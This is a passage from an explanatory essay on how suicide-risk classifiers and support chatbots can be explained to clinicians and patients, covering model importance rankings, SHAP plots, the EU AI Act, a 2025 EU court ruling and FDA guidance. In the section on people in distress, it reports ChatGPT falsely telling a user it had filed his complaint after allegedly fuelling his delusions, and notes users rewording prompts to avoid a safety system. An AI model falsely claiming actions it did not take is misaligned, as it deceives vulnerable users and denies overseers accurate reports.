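Readable inputs can also lead to conflicting conclusions about suicide risk. In the 2025 preprint, active suicidal thoughts indicated imminent risk more strongly than passive suicidal thoughts or depressed mood. In their second study, Low and colleagues used the lexicon's factors to predict which crisis conversations would lead to a call to emergency services. Active thoughts and planning ranked below both, with an importance of 235, compared with 339 for passive thoughts and 624 for depressed mood. Lethal means had the highest importance, at 5,107.

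The comparison group probably explains much of this. The researchers compared the emergency cases with people who had suicidal desires but no plan, means or timeframe. Suicidal thoughts therefore did little to separate the groups, while lethal means separated them almost by definition. A counsellor who saw only the ranking might wrongly conclude that depressed mood is a more urgent sign than active planning.

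Low and colleagues call this model interpretable, but it combines many decision trees, and by their own definition of explainability, such models are hard for people to follow. The clinical names of its inputs help, but a reader still can't work out a score by hand.

Rudin's position therefore seems right as a demand on developers. As she suggests, anyone selling a transformer for this work should have to publish the accuracy of the best readable model on the same patients. If the two are about equally accurate, the readable model is the better choice because staff can see more of its mistakes, though it would still need the same validation as the transformer.

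### What people in distress need to know

Most of this debate is about clinicians, but Pendse and colleagues argue that people in severe distress have a particular right to understand the systems they use. They cite research suggesting that distress makes it harder to process new information and easier to jump to conclusions. People in acute distress may also accept information as fact and act on it as an instruction, especially if it seems to come from an authority. This makes it harder for them to question an output that comes with no context.

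The argument is about chatbots that offer support, not risk classifiers. It applies most directly where a chatbot's safety system detects suicidal language and changes or ends the conversation, because no clinician reviews the decision before it affects the person. Pendse and colleagues describe users who felt shocked and rejected when this happened and couldn't see why one subject was allowed and another wasn't. Some learned to word their prompts to avoid triggering the safety system.

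Pendse and colleagues want users to be able to understand how an output came about, know the limits of the support on offer, and reflect on the output instead of treating it as an order. They don't think the answer is to show people more of the model's workings. Raw reasoning could do harm, since someone who reads "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs" may well feel manipulated.

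They also want informed consent to be a continuing conversation and people to have somewhere to complain. They describe a man who believed ChatGPT had misled him into delusions about saving the world. When he tried to report this, ChatGPT falsely led him to believe it had filed a report, and OpenAI's support team sent boilerplate replies.

The paper doesn't test its proposals, and the research on distress is another reason for caution. If people in crisis tend to accept what an authority tells them, a patient might take "your message resembles those of people at high risk" as a statement of what will happen to her.

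A clinician using a patient's risk score needs to know how often such scores are wrong for similar patients and what to ask next. The patient needs to know that software reads her messages, who sees the result, what may happen to her because of it, and how to correct a mistake. She can't learn any of this from a SHAP plot, but a nurse could tell her most of it in plain words: "Our software flagged your message. I read it myself, and I'm calling because you said your family would cope better without you." This explanation is honest only if the nurse did read the message and would have called because of it.

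### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk if it is or contains AI and needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment under the EU's medical device rules, so a suicide risk classifier sold for clinical use would almost certainly be high-risk. The Act also separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients and prioritising emergency calls.

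Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a particular method.

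Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision, but only for systems on the separate list. A patient could be entitled to an explanation when an emergency triage system is used, but not when a classifier is high-risk only because it is a medical device. This difference seems hard to justify from a patient's perspective, since either system could affect whether she gets help.

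None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person can demand to know the procedure and principles actually used to process their data. A company can't meet this demand by handing over a formula. The court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could help. The ruling concerns decisions made by automated means, so it would matter most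 to a service that bases decisions on the score alone.

### What US guidance requires

Congress exempted some decision support software from US medical device rules. One condition for the exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The law doesn't make this a condition for using the software.

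The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's method, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The professional should also see the patient information the software used and be told of any that is missing. The FDA doesn't expect software for urgent decisions to qualify, because the user may not have time to review this information. That would probably exclude a tool that a crisis service uses to decide whom to call in the next few minutes.

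The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so an app that shows a risk score to patients falls outside it. A tool for a crisis line's volunteer counsellors probably does too. If software doesn't qualify for the exemption, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device and ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. A developer who can't let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations may therefore have to do more validation instead.

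### Would a word projection or SHAP plot be enough?

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a word projection or a SHAP plot, and either plot alone is unlikely to meet their requirements.

| Requirement | Word projection | SHAP plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help staff interpret the output (EU) | Very little | Partly, if staff know its limits |
| Explain the decision to the patient (EU) | No | No |
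| Let a clinician review the basis (US) | No | Unlikely |

A developer could reasonably include a word projection in the documentation to describe the training data, but the projection gives no basis for a recommendation about one person.

A SHAP plot is at least about the right message and the right score, and a European hospital could present it as one of the interpretation tools that support human oversight. Staff would need to know that a long bar for "hopeless" can appear even when the patient wrote "not hopeless". They would still need error rates, including those for groups such as teenagers. The plot can't explain a decision to the patient because it doesn't show how the clinician used the score.

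The US condition is harder to meet. A clinician who learns that "dog" added 0.13 to a score can't check whether it should have, because no clinical rule connects the word to the score. The Suicide Risk Lexicon would come closer to meeting the condition, since a clinician can compare each match with the message and judge whether that risk factor is present, but the weights would still need supporting evidence.

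Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model fits the European court's suggestion better than either plot. If the service acts on scores above 0.7 and the patient's score falls below that without the sentence about her dog, she learns that this sentence put her over the threshold. She can then explain that she is moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets.
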